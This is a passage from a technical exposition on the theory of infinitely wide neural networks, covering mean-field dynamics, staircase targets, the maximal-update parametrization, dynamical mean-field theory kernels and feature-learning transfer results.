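$$G_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,a\varphi(w\cdot x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,a\varphi(w\cdot x)\big] - \int \mathbb{E}\big[a\varphi(w\cdot x)\,a'\varphi(w'\cdot x)\big]\,\rho(d\theta').$$

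Each neuron's parameters move in the direction that increases $G_\rho$. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treat the neurons as interacting particles. The target attracts each neuron toward parameters whose output resembles the target, and the other neurons repel it from output they already supply.

### The equation for the distribution

If every neuron at position $\theta$ moves with velocity $\nabla G_\rho(\theta)$, the density changes according to

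$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla G_\rho\big).$$

The right-hand side is the net flow of neurons into a small region around $\theta$. Neurons cannot appear, vanish or jump, so the density in a region rises only when more arrive than leave. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen call this equation the distributional dynamics in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018). Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's derivation shows that the equation holds at any width when gradients are exact and steps are very small. Width matters only through the starting distribution, which is $N$ random points for a finite network and a smooth density for an infinite one.

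The output still obeys the training equation of the kernel limit, but the neural tangent kernel is now an average over the current population,

$$K_t(x,x') = \int \big[\varphi(w\cdot x)\varphi(w\cdot x') + (x\cdot x')\,a^2\varphi'(w\cdot x)\varphi'(w\cdot x')\big]\,\rho_t(da,dw),$$

and so it changes as the neurons move. The lazy limit is the special case in which $\rho_t$ never leaves its initial value.

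A very small example has an exact solution. Let the input be a single number $x$ with mean square one, let $\varphi$ be the identity, and let the target be $y = x$. The output is then $f(x) = mx$, where $m$ is the average of $aw$ over the population, and the equations of motion reduce to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1-m)\,a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-m)\,w.$$

Let $s$ be the integral of $1-m$ over the training time so far. For every neuron, $a+w$ has grown by a factor of $e^{s}$ and $a-w$ has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-s}$. If $a$ and $w$ start as independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one, the average of $aw$ is $\sinh 2s$. Training stops when this average reaches 1, at $s \approx 0.44$. By then $a$ and $w$ each have variance 1.41 and their correlation is 0.71, so the initially round cloud of neurons has stretched into an ellipse along the line $a = w$. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ rule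 with 10,000 neurons, the average of $aw$ would need to change by only about 0.01, and the cloud would stay nearly round.

### Self-consistency

In this example, the number $m$ determines how every neuron moves, and the neurons together determine $m$. One could guess any history for $m$ and compute how the neurons would move, but only one guess matches the history of $m$ that those neurons produce. A solution with this property is called *self-consistent*. In general, the whole output function $f$ plays the role of $m$.

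Each neuron supplies only $1/N$ of the output, so it has little effect on the others. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proved that the parameters of any fixed number of neurons become statistically independent as the width grows, even though all the neurons train together. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos.

Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, tested self-consistency directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two inputs, with unlimited data. Each neuron then has two input weights, so the whole population can be plotted in two dimensions. After training, the plot had the shape of a clover leaf. They froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each from its own random start, to do the task in combination with the background. Plotted together, the new neurons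 formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When the background came from a network closer to the Gaussian-process regime, the new neurons did not match it.

The agreement is visual and comes from one small task. It also concerns a fixed background, whereas in the solvable example the background changes throughout training. The final background in that example fits the target exactly, so it would exert no force on a new neuron and leave it where it started. A finished population can reproduce itself only if some error remains, for instance because a penalty on large weights stops the fit short of perfection. For training with such a penalty (of strength $\lambda$) and with added noise (of strength $T$), Mei and colleagues prove that the final distribution satisfies

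$$\rho(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{T}\big[G_\rho(\theta) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2\big]\Big),$$

which is self-consistency in this static form, and Bayesian mean-field theories build on conditions of the same kind.

Neurons in the limit can divide up a task even though they are independent once the population is given. Suppose the target has two parts, and some neurons quickly learn the first. The remaining error contains only the second part, so the force on every other neuron now points toward that part. Each neuron is affected by the others only through this shared error. The limit therefore excludes a division of labor that depends on particular neurons. If a single neuron were indispensable in a real network, a positive fraction of the population would have to fill its role in the limit.

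### What the convergence theorems assume

Mei and colleagues proved that a network of $N$ neurons follows the distribution equation to within an error of roughly $\sqrt{D/N}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters per neuron. They assume a bounded activation function, smooth average forces, small steps and training that uses each example only once. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with training time, so it is weak for long runs. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos allow unbounded gradients, but they too require a bounded, smooth $\varphi$, which excludes the ReLU.

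In practice the approximation is much more accurate than these bounds guarantee. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons to distinguish two Gaussian clouds of points in 40 dimensions, with the same center and different spreads. Histograms of the lengths of the weight vectors closely matched a numerical solution of the equation during training. On MNIST, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos found nearly identical distributions of output weights at widths of 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000. For targets that depend on a single direction of the input, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna have since proved that the approximation holds throughout training with a number of neurons polynomial in the input dimension (*Mean-field analysis of polynomial-width two-layer neural network beyond finite time horizon*, 2025).

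Even if a network follows the equation perfectly, it may end at a poor fit. The loss is a convex function of $\rho$, because mixing two populations mixes their outputs in the same proportion. This would rule out bad local minima if training could change $\rho$ freely, but neurons have to move continuously and can get stuck on the way. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if the distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires that a neuron's output scale simply with its weights, as it does with the output weight $a$, and that the initial population cover all directions. Only an infinite population can satisfy the second requirement. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate or a sufficient width for a finite network. In a two-dimensional example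 with a target made of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

Chizat and Bach point out that a similar guarantee of reaching a global minimum is much easier to prove for frozen neurons spread over the whole parameter space, with only the output weights trained. The guarantee alone is therefore no reason to prefer moving neurons. But the number of frozen neurons needed grows exponentially with dimension, while on several synthetic problems moving neurons succeeded with only slightly more neurons than the target contained. This growth also limits, in practice, Sernau's argument that an infinite random layer already holds every neuron that training could produce.

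When the conditions don't hold, training can fail, and the equation predicts this too. Mei and colleagues gave the two-cloud task to a network whose $\varphi$ first falls and then rises. The network reached a low loss from one scale of initial weights but stayed at a high loss from another, and the numerical solution of the equation tracked the loss in both cases.

### The richness multiplier

Atanasov and colleagues add an output multiplier to the $1/\sqrt N$ rule. Putting a multiplier $\alpha$ in front of the average instead gives the output $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i a_i\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$, with the learning rate again scaled as $\alpha^{-2}$. In this form, $\alpha = 1$ is the mean-field rule and $\alpha = \sqrt N$ is the $1/\sqrt N$ rule. Here $\alpha$ is the *richness multiplier*, and smaller values give richer training.

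Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a student network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a teacher network of three neurons. The rich run used $\alpha = 0.1$ and the lazy run used $\alpha = 30$. For 200 neurons, the $1/\sqrt N$ rule corresponds to $\alpha \approx 14$, so the rich setting is below the range spanned by the standard rules and the lazy setting is above it.

The solvable example shows what happens in between. With the multiplier, the average of $aw$ has to reach $1/\alpha$ instead of 1, and the trained population comes out as follows:

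| Richness multiplier $\alpha$ | Variance of $a$ and of $w$ (initially 1) | Correlation of $a$ and $w$ (initially 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 1.0006 | 0.03 |

There is no threshold in this range. By the formal definition, an infinitely wide network is rich at every fixed $\alpha$, even at 30, because the movement of its neurons does not shrink with width. It becomes lazy only if $\alpha$ grows with $N$. This distinction has no meaning for a single network, because at 900 neurons $\alpha = 30$ and the $1/\sqrt N$ rule are the same setting. So it makes more sense to ask how rich a finite network is than which regime it belongs to.

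Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) ran the original version of the experiment in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, using 20 student neurons and varying the size of the initial weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four, so large initial weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$. In another experiment, with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, test error rose as larger initial weights made training lazier, until it leveled off at the error of the linearized network.

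Chizat and colleagues trained a widened convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It reached 89.7% accuracy normally and 61.7% in a lazy version, with its output multiplied by ten million. Frozen representations don't account for all of this drop. The lazy version classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, which they attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. The exact kernels of Arora and colleagues, which also use fixed representations, had reached 77%.

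### Staircase functions

The clearest advantage of moving neurons appears on targets that depend on a few unknown inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of $d$ random signs, where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are three of the inputs and the network does not know which:

$$y = z_1z_2z_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3.$$

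Any method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either function, by a counting argument like the one given above for kernels. A mean-field network can learn the second function, called a *staircase*, from order $d$ examples, but not the first.

The force on a single neuron explains the difference. Let $u_1, u_2, u_3$ be its weights on the three relevant inputs. All its weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the preactivation at order one, so for large $d$ the three $u$'s start close to zero. The other $d-3$ inputs together add what amounts to Gaussian noise $g$. The first relevant weight changes at the rate

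$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)\,\varphi'(u_1z_1+u_2z_2+u_3z_3+g)\,z_1\big].$$

While the $u$'s are zero, neither $\varphi'$ nor $f$ depends on the relevant inputs, and the force on $u_1$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,z_1]$. For the staircase this expectation equals 1, because $z_1\cdot z_1 = 1$ and the other two terms average to zero, so $u_1$ grows.

At first there is no force on $u_2$, since $\mathbb{E}[y\,z_2] = 0$. But once $u_1$ is nonzero, $\varphi'$ varies with $z_1$, and to first order this adds a force on $u_2$ proportional to $a\,u_1\,\mathbb{E}[y\,z_1z_2]$. The staircase contains the term $z_1z_2$, so this correlation is 1 and $u_2$ grows as well. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ both nonzero, the term $z_1z_2z_3$ does the same for $u_3$. (Each step also needs a particular derivative of $\varphi$ not to vanish on average.)

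For $y = z_1z_2z_3$ alone, $\mathbb{E}[y\,z_1] = \mathbb{E}[z_2z_3] = 0$, and the same holds for the other two inputs. None of the three weights starts to move, so the later forces never arise. At finite $d$ the $u$'s are not exactly zero, which leaves a force on $u_1$ proportional to $u_2u_3$, or about $1/d$. With 100 inputs, that is about a hundredth of the force the staircase provides, so the product is harder to learn but not impossible.

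Order $d$ examples suffice to learn the staircase because the training time needed does not depend on $d$. *The merged-staircase property* analyzes training that uses each example once, with steps of about $1/d$ to average out the noise from irrelevant inputs, so the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the number of examples needed, while a kernel method needs eight times as many. The kernel method can also learn $z_1$ from few examples, but its measure of similarity does not change during training, so learning $z_1$ does not help it learn $z_1z_2$.

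Abbe and colleagues generalize the example using the merged-staircase property. A target has this property if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. For example, $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ has the property, but $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ does not. Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary for learning from on the order of $d$ examples in the mean-field regime, and that it is sufficient except in a negligible set of cases, some highly symmetric. The results assume that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as $d$ grows, and they allow the learning rates and other settings to be chosen to suit the target.

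### Four levels, but one hidden layer

For a two-layer network, the mean-field limit makes direct predictions at three of the four levels. The distribution of neurons solves the equation, and the learned function and the feature kernel are both averages over that distribution. In general, solving the equation is as hard as training the network, and it becomes easy mainly when the task has symmetries. In one of Mei and colleagues' tasks, the two classes differed only within a 60-dimensional subspace of a 320-dimensional input. Because of the symmetry, four numbers were enough to describe each neuron, and the resulting equation reproduced the long plateaus in the loss of an 800-neuron ReLU network.

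The fourth level, the mechanism, is implicit in the distribution, but extracting it takes further analysis. The staircase calculation does this for one family of targets, explaining which inputs the neurons come to depend on and in what order.

None of this extends easily to deep networks. With one hidden layer, a neuron has the same number of parameters at any width, so the population lies in a space of fixed dimension. A neuron in a second hidden layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first, so the dimension of its parameter space grows with the width. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives a limit for any fixed number of layers, but the output depends on whole paths of weights from input to output. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's equation covers deep networks if only the last hidden layer widens; each "neuron" is then a small network. Vaintrob and Greenspan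 expect mean-field descriptions to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. The limits theorists now use for deep networks start instead from scaling rules for each layer.

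## Word embeddings at infinite width: the maximal-update parametrization

In a two-layer network, dividing the output by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ keeps the neurons' weights changing during training as the width grows. Dividing by $N$ in every layer of a deeper network does not work, because each neuron in the second hidden layer would average $N$ contributions of random sign. These mostly cancel, so the neuron's preactivation would shrink as $N^{-1/2}$ and the signal would fade on its way to the output. Deep networks therefore need different scaling in different layers. Yang and Hu classified the scalings that use powers of the width and proved that only one lets every layer learn as fast as it can without anything diverging. They called it the *maximal-update parametrization*, or μP.

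### Multiplier, initial variance and learning rate

For a network with hidden layers of width $N$, Yang and Hu write the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ as

$$W^\ell = N^{-a_\ell}\, w^\ell,$$

and training adjusts the entries of $w^\ell$. These start as normal random numbers with variance $N^{-2b_\ell}$. The learning rate is $\eta N^{-c}$, where $\eta$ is the same at every width. The exponents $a$, $b$ and $c$ thus set a fixed multiplier, the initial variance and the learning rate, and any choice of them is an *abc-parametrization*.

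All layers share $c$, but the multiplier also scales the gradient, so each layer effectively has its own learning rate. Measured on $W^\ell$ itself, it is $\eta N^{-c-2a_\ell}$. Adding a number to every $a$, subtracting it from every $b$ and subtracting twice that number from $c$ therefore changes nothing about training. With one hidden layer, the mean-field and μP columns in this table are the same rule in two notations:

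| | Standard | NTK | Mean-field (one hidden layer) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input matrix, $a$ and $b$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1/2, 1/2 |
| Hidden matrices, $a$ and $b$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | none | 0, 1/2 |
| Output matrix, $a$ and $b$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Learning-rate exponent $c$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Infinite-width limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

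The standard column has $c = 1$, which Yang and Hu prove is the smallest stable value. With the software default of $c = 0$, training diverges at large width. Finite networks with standard settings and larger learning rates can still learn features. Compared with the NTK column, μP divides the variance of the initial output weights by $N$ and multiplies the learning rate of every earlier layer by $N$.

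### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Yang and Hu call a parametrization *stable* if preactivations start at order one and neither they nor the output diverges during training as width grows, and *nontrivial* if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit. Their Dynamical Dichotomy theorem covers every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization of a fully connected network. In the limit, either training can change the last hidden layer's representation or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, a number of steps that does not grow with width, and an activation function that is either tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

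The reason is how far the neurons move. Suppose training moves each neuron in the last hidden layer by about $N^{-q}$. (Karkada's exponent $r$, which measures the movement of the whole layer, is $1/2 - q$.) If $q$ is positive, the movement vanishes with width and the linear approximation behind the kernel limit holds, so the change in output is proportional to the error and to the learning rate. If $q$ is zero, each neuron moves a finite distance and the curvature of the activation function matters. With tanh, a learning rate ten times larger moves a preactivation ten times as far, but the activation cannot exceed 1, so the change in output is no longer proportional to the learning rate and no fixed kernel can reproduce it. If $q$ is negative, training is unstable.

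The theorem requires the curvature. If we train only the first layer of a linear network, its representations change but its kernel stays fixed, so the theorem fails.

The theorem also rules out an intermediate limit that adds a few more Taylor terms to the kernel dynamics, since no abc-parametrization has one. Yang and Hu prove that any parametrization that allows feature learning also allows the feature kernel to change, so none lets representations change only by rotation, with their inner products fixed. This matters for transfer because a new readout trained on a rotated representation would do no better than one trained on the original.

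In a feature-learning limit, the network's current output also does not determine its next training step. Yang and Hu illustrate this with two ReLU networks whose outputs are zero everywhere. The first is an untrained μP network, which learns normally. In the second, an extreme training history has pushed every neuron into the range where the ReLU is flat, so the gradients are zero and the network cannot learn.

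The definition of feature learning requires only that some training run changes the representation of some input, so the theorem does not imply that the representation changes much on a given task.

### Deriving μP for one hidden matrix

Take a hidden matrix $W$ that turns incoming activations $u$ into preactivations $h = Wu$, and to keep the algebra short let the output be $f = v\cdot h$. The entries of $u$ have order one and the entries of $W$ have variance $1/N$, so the entries of $h$ also have order one. Let the output weights $v_i$ have size $N^{-p}$ and let $\epsilon$ be the learning rate for $W$. With error $e = y - f$, one step of gradient descent gives

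$$\delta W = \epsilon e\, v u^\top, \qquad \delta h = \epsilon e\,(u\cdot u)\,v, \qquad \delta f = \epsilon e\,(u\cdot u)(v\cdot v).$$

Here $u\cdot u$ is about $N$ and $v\cdot v$ is about $N^{1-2p}$, so each preactivation moves by about $\epsilon N^{1-p}$ and the output by about $\epsilon N^{2-2p}$. Both changes are of order one only if $p = 1$ and $\epsilon$ is of order one, which are the μP values. The standard and NTK rules have $p = 1/2$. For the output to change by order one under these rules, $\epsilon$ must be $1/N$, and each preactivation then moves by only $N^{-1/2}$, as in the two-layer network.

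The same reasoning gives the learning rates for the other two matrices. Since the output weights are of size $1/N$, the gradient reaching the first hidden layer is also of size $1/N$. The input has a fixed number of entries, so no sum over $N$ terms compensates for this, and the input matrix needs a learning rate of order $N$. The output does sum over $N$ terms, so the output weights need a learning rate of order $1/N$.

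This effect is hard to see in individual weights. An entry of $\delta W$ has size $1/N$ and an entry of the initial $W$ has size $1/\sqrt N$, so at width 10,000 the update is 1% of the initial weight. The update still changes $h$ by as much as the initial matrix contributes, because all its entries line up with $u$. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, measures this effect correctly. It is about 2 for the initial $W$ at any width and $\epsilon |e|\,|v|\,|u|$ for the update, which is also of order one under μP. Equivalently, μP requires the initial matrix and its update in every layer to have spectral norms of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs.

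The calculation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but people usually train large models with Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. In its first step, Adam essentially replaces every entry of the gradient by its sign. The update to $W$ then has entries of size $\epsilon$ whatever the size of $v$, and it moves each preactivation by about $\epsilon N$, so the learning rate for hidden matrices has to be of order $1/N$. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, proved that the dichotomy also holds for Adam and similar optimizers. A kernel limit still exists with adaptive steps, although the output then responds to the errors nonlinearly. The same work gives the μP limit for essentially any architecture, and an earlier paper in the series had used μP with Adam to transfer tuned settings from narrow networks to wide ones.

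### Word embeddings and few-shot learning

Yang and Hu tested the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word, called an *embedding*, from the words that appear near it. Their network averages the input codes of the words in a short window of text, passes the average through one linear hidden layer and scores every word in the vocabulary as a candidate for the missing word. After training, the hidden representation of a single word is its embedding.

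The infinite-width network can be computed exactly because its hidden layer is linear. Each neuron's weights remain linear combinations of that neuron's initial weights, with the same coefficients for all neurons, so only the coefficients need tracking. (In the solvable mean-field example, these were $\cosh s$ and $\sinh s$.) The limit is equivalent to a finite linear network with one hidden unit for each input and each output, or 142,582 units for the smaller of the two vocabularies, which has 71,291 words.

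The test consisted of analogies such as "what is to queen as man is to woman?" The model answers with the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with

$$h(\text{man}) - h(\text{woman}) + h(\text{queen}).$$

The training texts came from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia: text8 is its first 100 million characters after cleaning, and fil9 is a larger extract. The percentages of correct answers were:

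| Training text | μP, width 256 | μP, width 1,024 | μP, infinite width | NTK or Gaussian process, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The kernel limit's scores of zero follow from the theory alone, because its embeddings are random and the model therefore picks a word at random from the vocabulary. These scores show that the kernel limit can't describe learned embeddings, but they don't measure how well a kernel would predict missing words. The comparison between widths is more informative, since a network with 1,024 neurons scores within a percentage point of the maximal-update limit.

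Yang and Hu also plotted the embeddings of large US cities and of US states along their main directions of variation. The two groups are mixed at random in the NTK limit but separate under μP, more clearly at infinite width than at width 64. Interpretability researchers look for properties like "is a state" as directions in activation space, and the infinite-width μP limit produces such a direction.

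The analogy score and the plot depend only on inner products between embeddings, so the result concerns their geometry and any rotation of the hidden layer would leave it unchanged. Individual neurons carry no extra information in this model, because a linear combination of Gaussian weights is still Gaussian. Training changes how a neuron's responses to different words correlate, but it does not produce a group of neurons that respond to states.

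The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model sees one example of each of five new characters and must then classify another example of one of them, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Yang and Hu pretrained with first-order MAML, which looks for initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. The output weights carry over from pretraining to the new task, so the kernel limits are not guaranteed to fail here.

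A linear μP network with eight hidden neurons reached 64.5% accuracy, against 41.7% for the linear kernel limit. Wider μP networks approached the infinite-width μP limit from below, and that limit also did much better than kernels with ReLU activations. Both linear models compute linear functions of the pixels, so the gap between them must come from how they adapt, not from what they can express. Pretraining has changed the μP network's hidden layer so that a gradient step on five examples changes the output in useful ways, whereas the kernel still weighs all pixels as it did at the start.

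### One typical neuron per layer

Nonlinear deep networks need a more complex analysis, because each hidden matrix has $N\times N$ random entries and training uses them both to send activations forward and to send errors back. Yang and Hu use *Tensor Programs*, which express all of training as a sequence of three kinds of operation: multiplying a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to each coordinate, and averaging over coordinates. When $N$ is large, the coordinates of every vector in such a program behave like independent draws from one distribution. Fixed rules give the distribution after each operation, and by the "Master Theorem", averages over neurons converge to the corresponding expectations.

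The difficult rule concerns the double use of $W$. After one training step the activations $u$ contain a term proportional to $W^\top g$, where $g$ is the error signal sent back from the next layer. In the next forward pass $Wu$ therefore contains $WW^\top g$, whose $i$-th coordinate includes

$$g_i \sum_j W_{ij}^2 \approx g_i.$$

A neuron's new preactivation thus includes a copy of its own earlier error signal $g_i$, added to the Gaussian noise expected from a random matrix. Since $g_i$ is generally not Gaussian, the new preactivation is generally not Gaussian either.

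Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, reached the same limit with *dynamical mean-field theory* (DMFT), a method from statistical physics. Their description has two kernels for each layer, which compare inputs at different training times:

$$\Phi^\ell(x,x';t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i \varphi(h^\ell_i(x,t))\,\varphi(h^\ell_i(x',s)), \qquad G^\ell(x,x';t,s) = \frac1N\sum_i g^\ell_i(x,t)\,g^\ell_i(x',s).$$

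The first is the feature kernel, extended over time. The second, the gradient kernel, compares the gradients $g_i^\ell$, which measure how strongly each neuron affects the output. Multiplying each layer's feature kernel by the next layer's gradient kernel and summing over layers gives the neural tangent kernel at any moment, which is used to compute the change in the output.

The kernels in turn determine how a single typical neuron behaves:

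$$h^\ell(x,t) = u^\ell(x,t) + \gamma\int_0^t\! ds\sum_j\big[A^{\ell-1}(x,x_j;t,s) + e_j(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}(x,x_j;t,s)\big]\,g^\ell(x_j,s),$$

$$z^\ell(x,t) = r^\ell(x,t) + \gamma\int_0^t\! ds\sum_j\big[B^{\ell}(x,x_j;t,s) + e_j(s)\,G^{\ell+1}(x,x_j;t,s)\big]\,\varphi(h^\ell(x_j,s)), \qquad g^\ell = \varphi'(h^\ell)\,z^\ell.$$

Here $u^\ell$ and $r^\ell$ are random Gaussian functions that come from the initial weights. Their covariances are, respectively, the feature kernel of the layer below and the gradient kernel of the layer above. $A$ and $B$ account for the use of each weight matrix in both the forward and backward passes, and $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of the richness multiplier $\alpha$. The term with $\Phi$ describes learning. A neuron's response to $x$ shifts whenever the network makes an error $e_j$ on a training example $x_j$, by an amount that depends on how similar the representations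 of $x$ and $x_j$ are in the layer below and on how strongly the neuron affects the output on $x_j$. With one hidden layer, $A$ and $B$ vanish, and the equations reduce to the force on a neuron in the mean-field limit. When $\gamma = 0$, only the Gaussian parts remain, and the network is lazy.

The equations are self-consistent in the same sense as before. The kernels determine the distribution of neuron histories, and averages over that distribution must reproduce the kernels. The solution determines the learned function, which no longer depends on the random initialization. It also determines the geometry of every layer throughout training and the joint distribution of a neuron's responses to all inputs. From this distribution, one could calculate the share of neurons in a given layer that respond to 0s and 6s but to no other digit.

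The limit describes the wiring between neurons only implicitly. The learned part of the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer is $1/N$ times a sum, over examples and training steps, of the product of an error, $g_i$ and $\varphi(h_k)$. The histories of the two neurons therefore determine how strongly training connects them. However, the learned part is added to a random initial weight that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, so inspecting single weights would mostly show noise. Extracting a circuit would require further analysis that groups neurons by their histories.

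### What the equations cost to solve

Yang and Hu found that the infinite-width limit can feasibly be computed exactly only in special cases such as the linear Word2Vec model. Each training step nests the activation function inside itself once more. Even with a polynomial activation function, computing the limit after $t$ steps requires the expectation of a polynomial of degree on the order of $2^t$. For most other activation functions there is no formula, and sampling errors compound from step to step. Yang and Hu therefore checked nonlinear networks directly for only a few steps, using quadratic activations and widths of 1,024 and 4,096.

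Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid the exponential growth by guessing the kernels, simulating a sample of typical neurons with that guess, averaging over the sample to get better kernels, and repeating until the kernels stop changing. The solutions matched wide networks at several depths and strengths of feature learning, including some where approximations that assume weak feature learning failed. The computation now grows polynomially, but it is still large because every kernel has an entry for each pair of examples at each pair of times. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 time steps, each kernel has $10^{12}$ entries. A hidden matrix in a network of width 10,000 has $10^8$, so training the wide network usually takes much less computation than solving for its limit.

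One way around this is to solve only for the end of training. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, add weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights toward zero. For a suitable activation function such as the ReLU, the output then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K_t(x,x_j)\,e_j - \lambda f(x),$$

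where $\lambda$ is proportional to the strength of the decay. Once training has settled, the left side is zero and the output is a weighted sum of kernel values. Solving for the errors gives ordinary kernel regression, $f(x) = K(x,X)\,[K(X,X)+\lambda I]^{-1}y$, but with the kernel that training has produced. Without weight decay the influence of the initial weights never fades, and the formula fails. Lauditi and colleagues confirmed both cases with a two-layer network of width 5,000 and 300 CIFAR-10 images. This gives one precise condition for the finding of Vyas and colleagues that regression with a trained network's kernel performs about as well as the network.

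The adapted kernels had a lower test loss than lazy kernels when distinguishing airplanes from automobiles, except over a range of small training sets, where they overfit. Preactivations became visibly non-Gaussian as $\gamma$ increased, so individual neurons contained information that the kernel does not. In a five-layer ReLU network, the last layer's kernel aligned with the labels first, followed by those of earlier layers. The evidence for that network is weaker because the solver started from the trained network's kernels with some noise added. It returned to those kernels, which shows that they solve the equations but not that one could have predicted them without training the network.

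A second application is transfer. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* gives explicit formulas for a two-layer linear network that learns one linear target and then, with its hidden layer frozen, a second one. Pretraining with unlimited data stretches the representation along the direction of the first target by an amount $\chi = \sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1$. Suppose the second task has $\nu D$ examples in $D$ dimensions, with $\nu$ below 1, and let $m$ be the cosine of the angle between the two targets. The test loss is then

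$$(1-\nu)\Big[1 - m^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\Big)\Big].$$

For $\nu = 1/2$ this gives:

| Strength of feature learning in pretraining, $\gamma$ | Same target ($m=1$) | Partly aligned ($m=0.5$) | Unrelated ($m=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lazy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

In this model, feature learning never hurts when pretraining data is unlimited. When data is limited, pretraining stretches the representation along both the first task's target direction and a random direction that depends on the sample. At very large $\gamma$, only one direction remains, a mixture of these two. If pretraining used $D/2$ examples, the loss on the second task then stays at 0.5 no matter how much new data is added, even if both tasks have the same target. A network trained from scratch on $0.8D$ examples would reach a loss of 0.2.

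The formulas assume linear networks and structureless data, but the DMFT equations also matched nonlinear ReLU networks of width 20,000. Pretraining on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes lowered the test loss of networks then trained on 200 images from two other classes, at every strength of feature learning tried. With synthetic polynomial targets, pretraining on a linear target helped with a quadratic one, but pretraining on a degree-5 polynomial did not help with a quadratic one along a similar direction, because the network had learned rapidly varying features from the first task that were not useful for the second.

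### Whether the moved representations are better

μP guarantees movement, and the transfer results show that movement can help or hurt. Göring and colleagues propose keeping the two apart. They measure the *strength* of feature learning by how much a representation changes and its *quality* by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its initial neural tangent kernel. On staircase-like functions the quality is high. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, the network's error is smaller than the kernel's by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10 the two have similar errors up to about 10,000 examples.

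Their comparison of true and shuffled labels showed that kernel-based measures of the strength of feature learning do not track the quality of the features. They also tried a measure from research on superposition, which estimates the fraction of a dimension dedicated to each direction. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on 20,000 examples with shuffled labels, a few directions had substantial values and the rest were near zero, a pattern usually taken as a sign of feature learning. With true labels, the values were spread out. The network trained on shuffled labels therefore had apparently cleaner features, but it had learned nothing that generalized. Its test loss was 6.4, compared with 0.0000002 for the network trained on true labels.

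These experiments used finite networks and mostly synthetic targets. The staircase results suggest that feature learning is important, and the other results do not show otherwise.

A convergence theorem for deep μP networks establishes one property that representations keep as they move. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove that in an infinitely wide, fully connected μP network the representations of the training inputs stay linearly independent in every layer, however far they move. This has a consequence for where training can stop. The output weights stop changing only when

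$$\sum_j e_j\,\varphi(h^L(x_j)) = 0,$$

where $L$ is the last hidden layer. If the representations are linearly independent, every error $e_j$ must then be zero. So if training converges, it converges to a perfect fit. The theorem does not establish that training converges, or how quickly.

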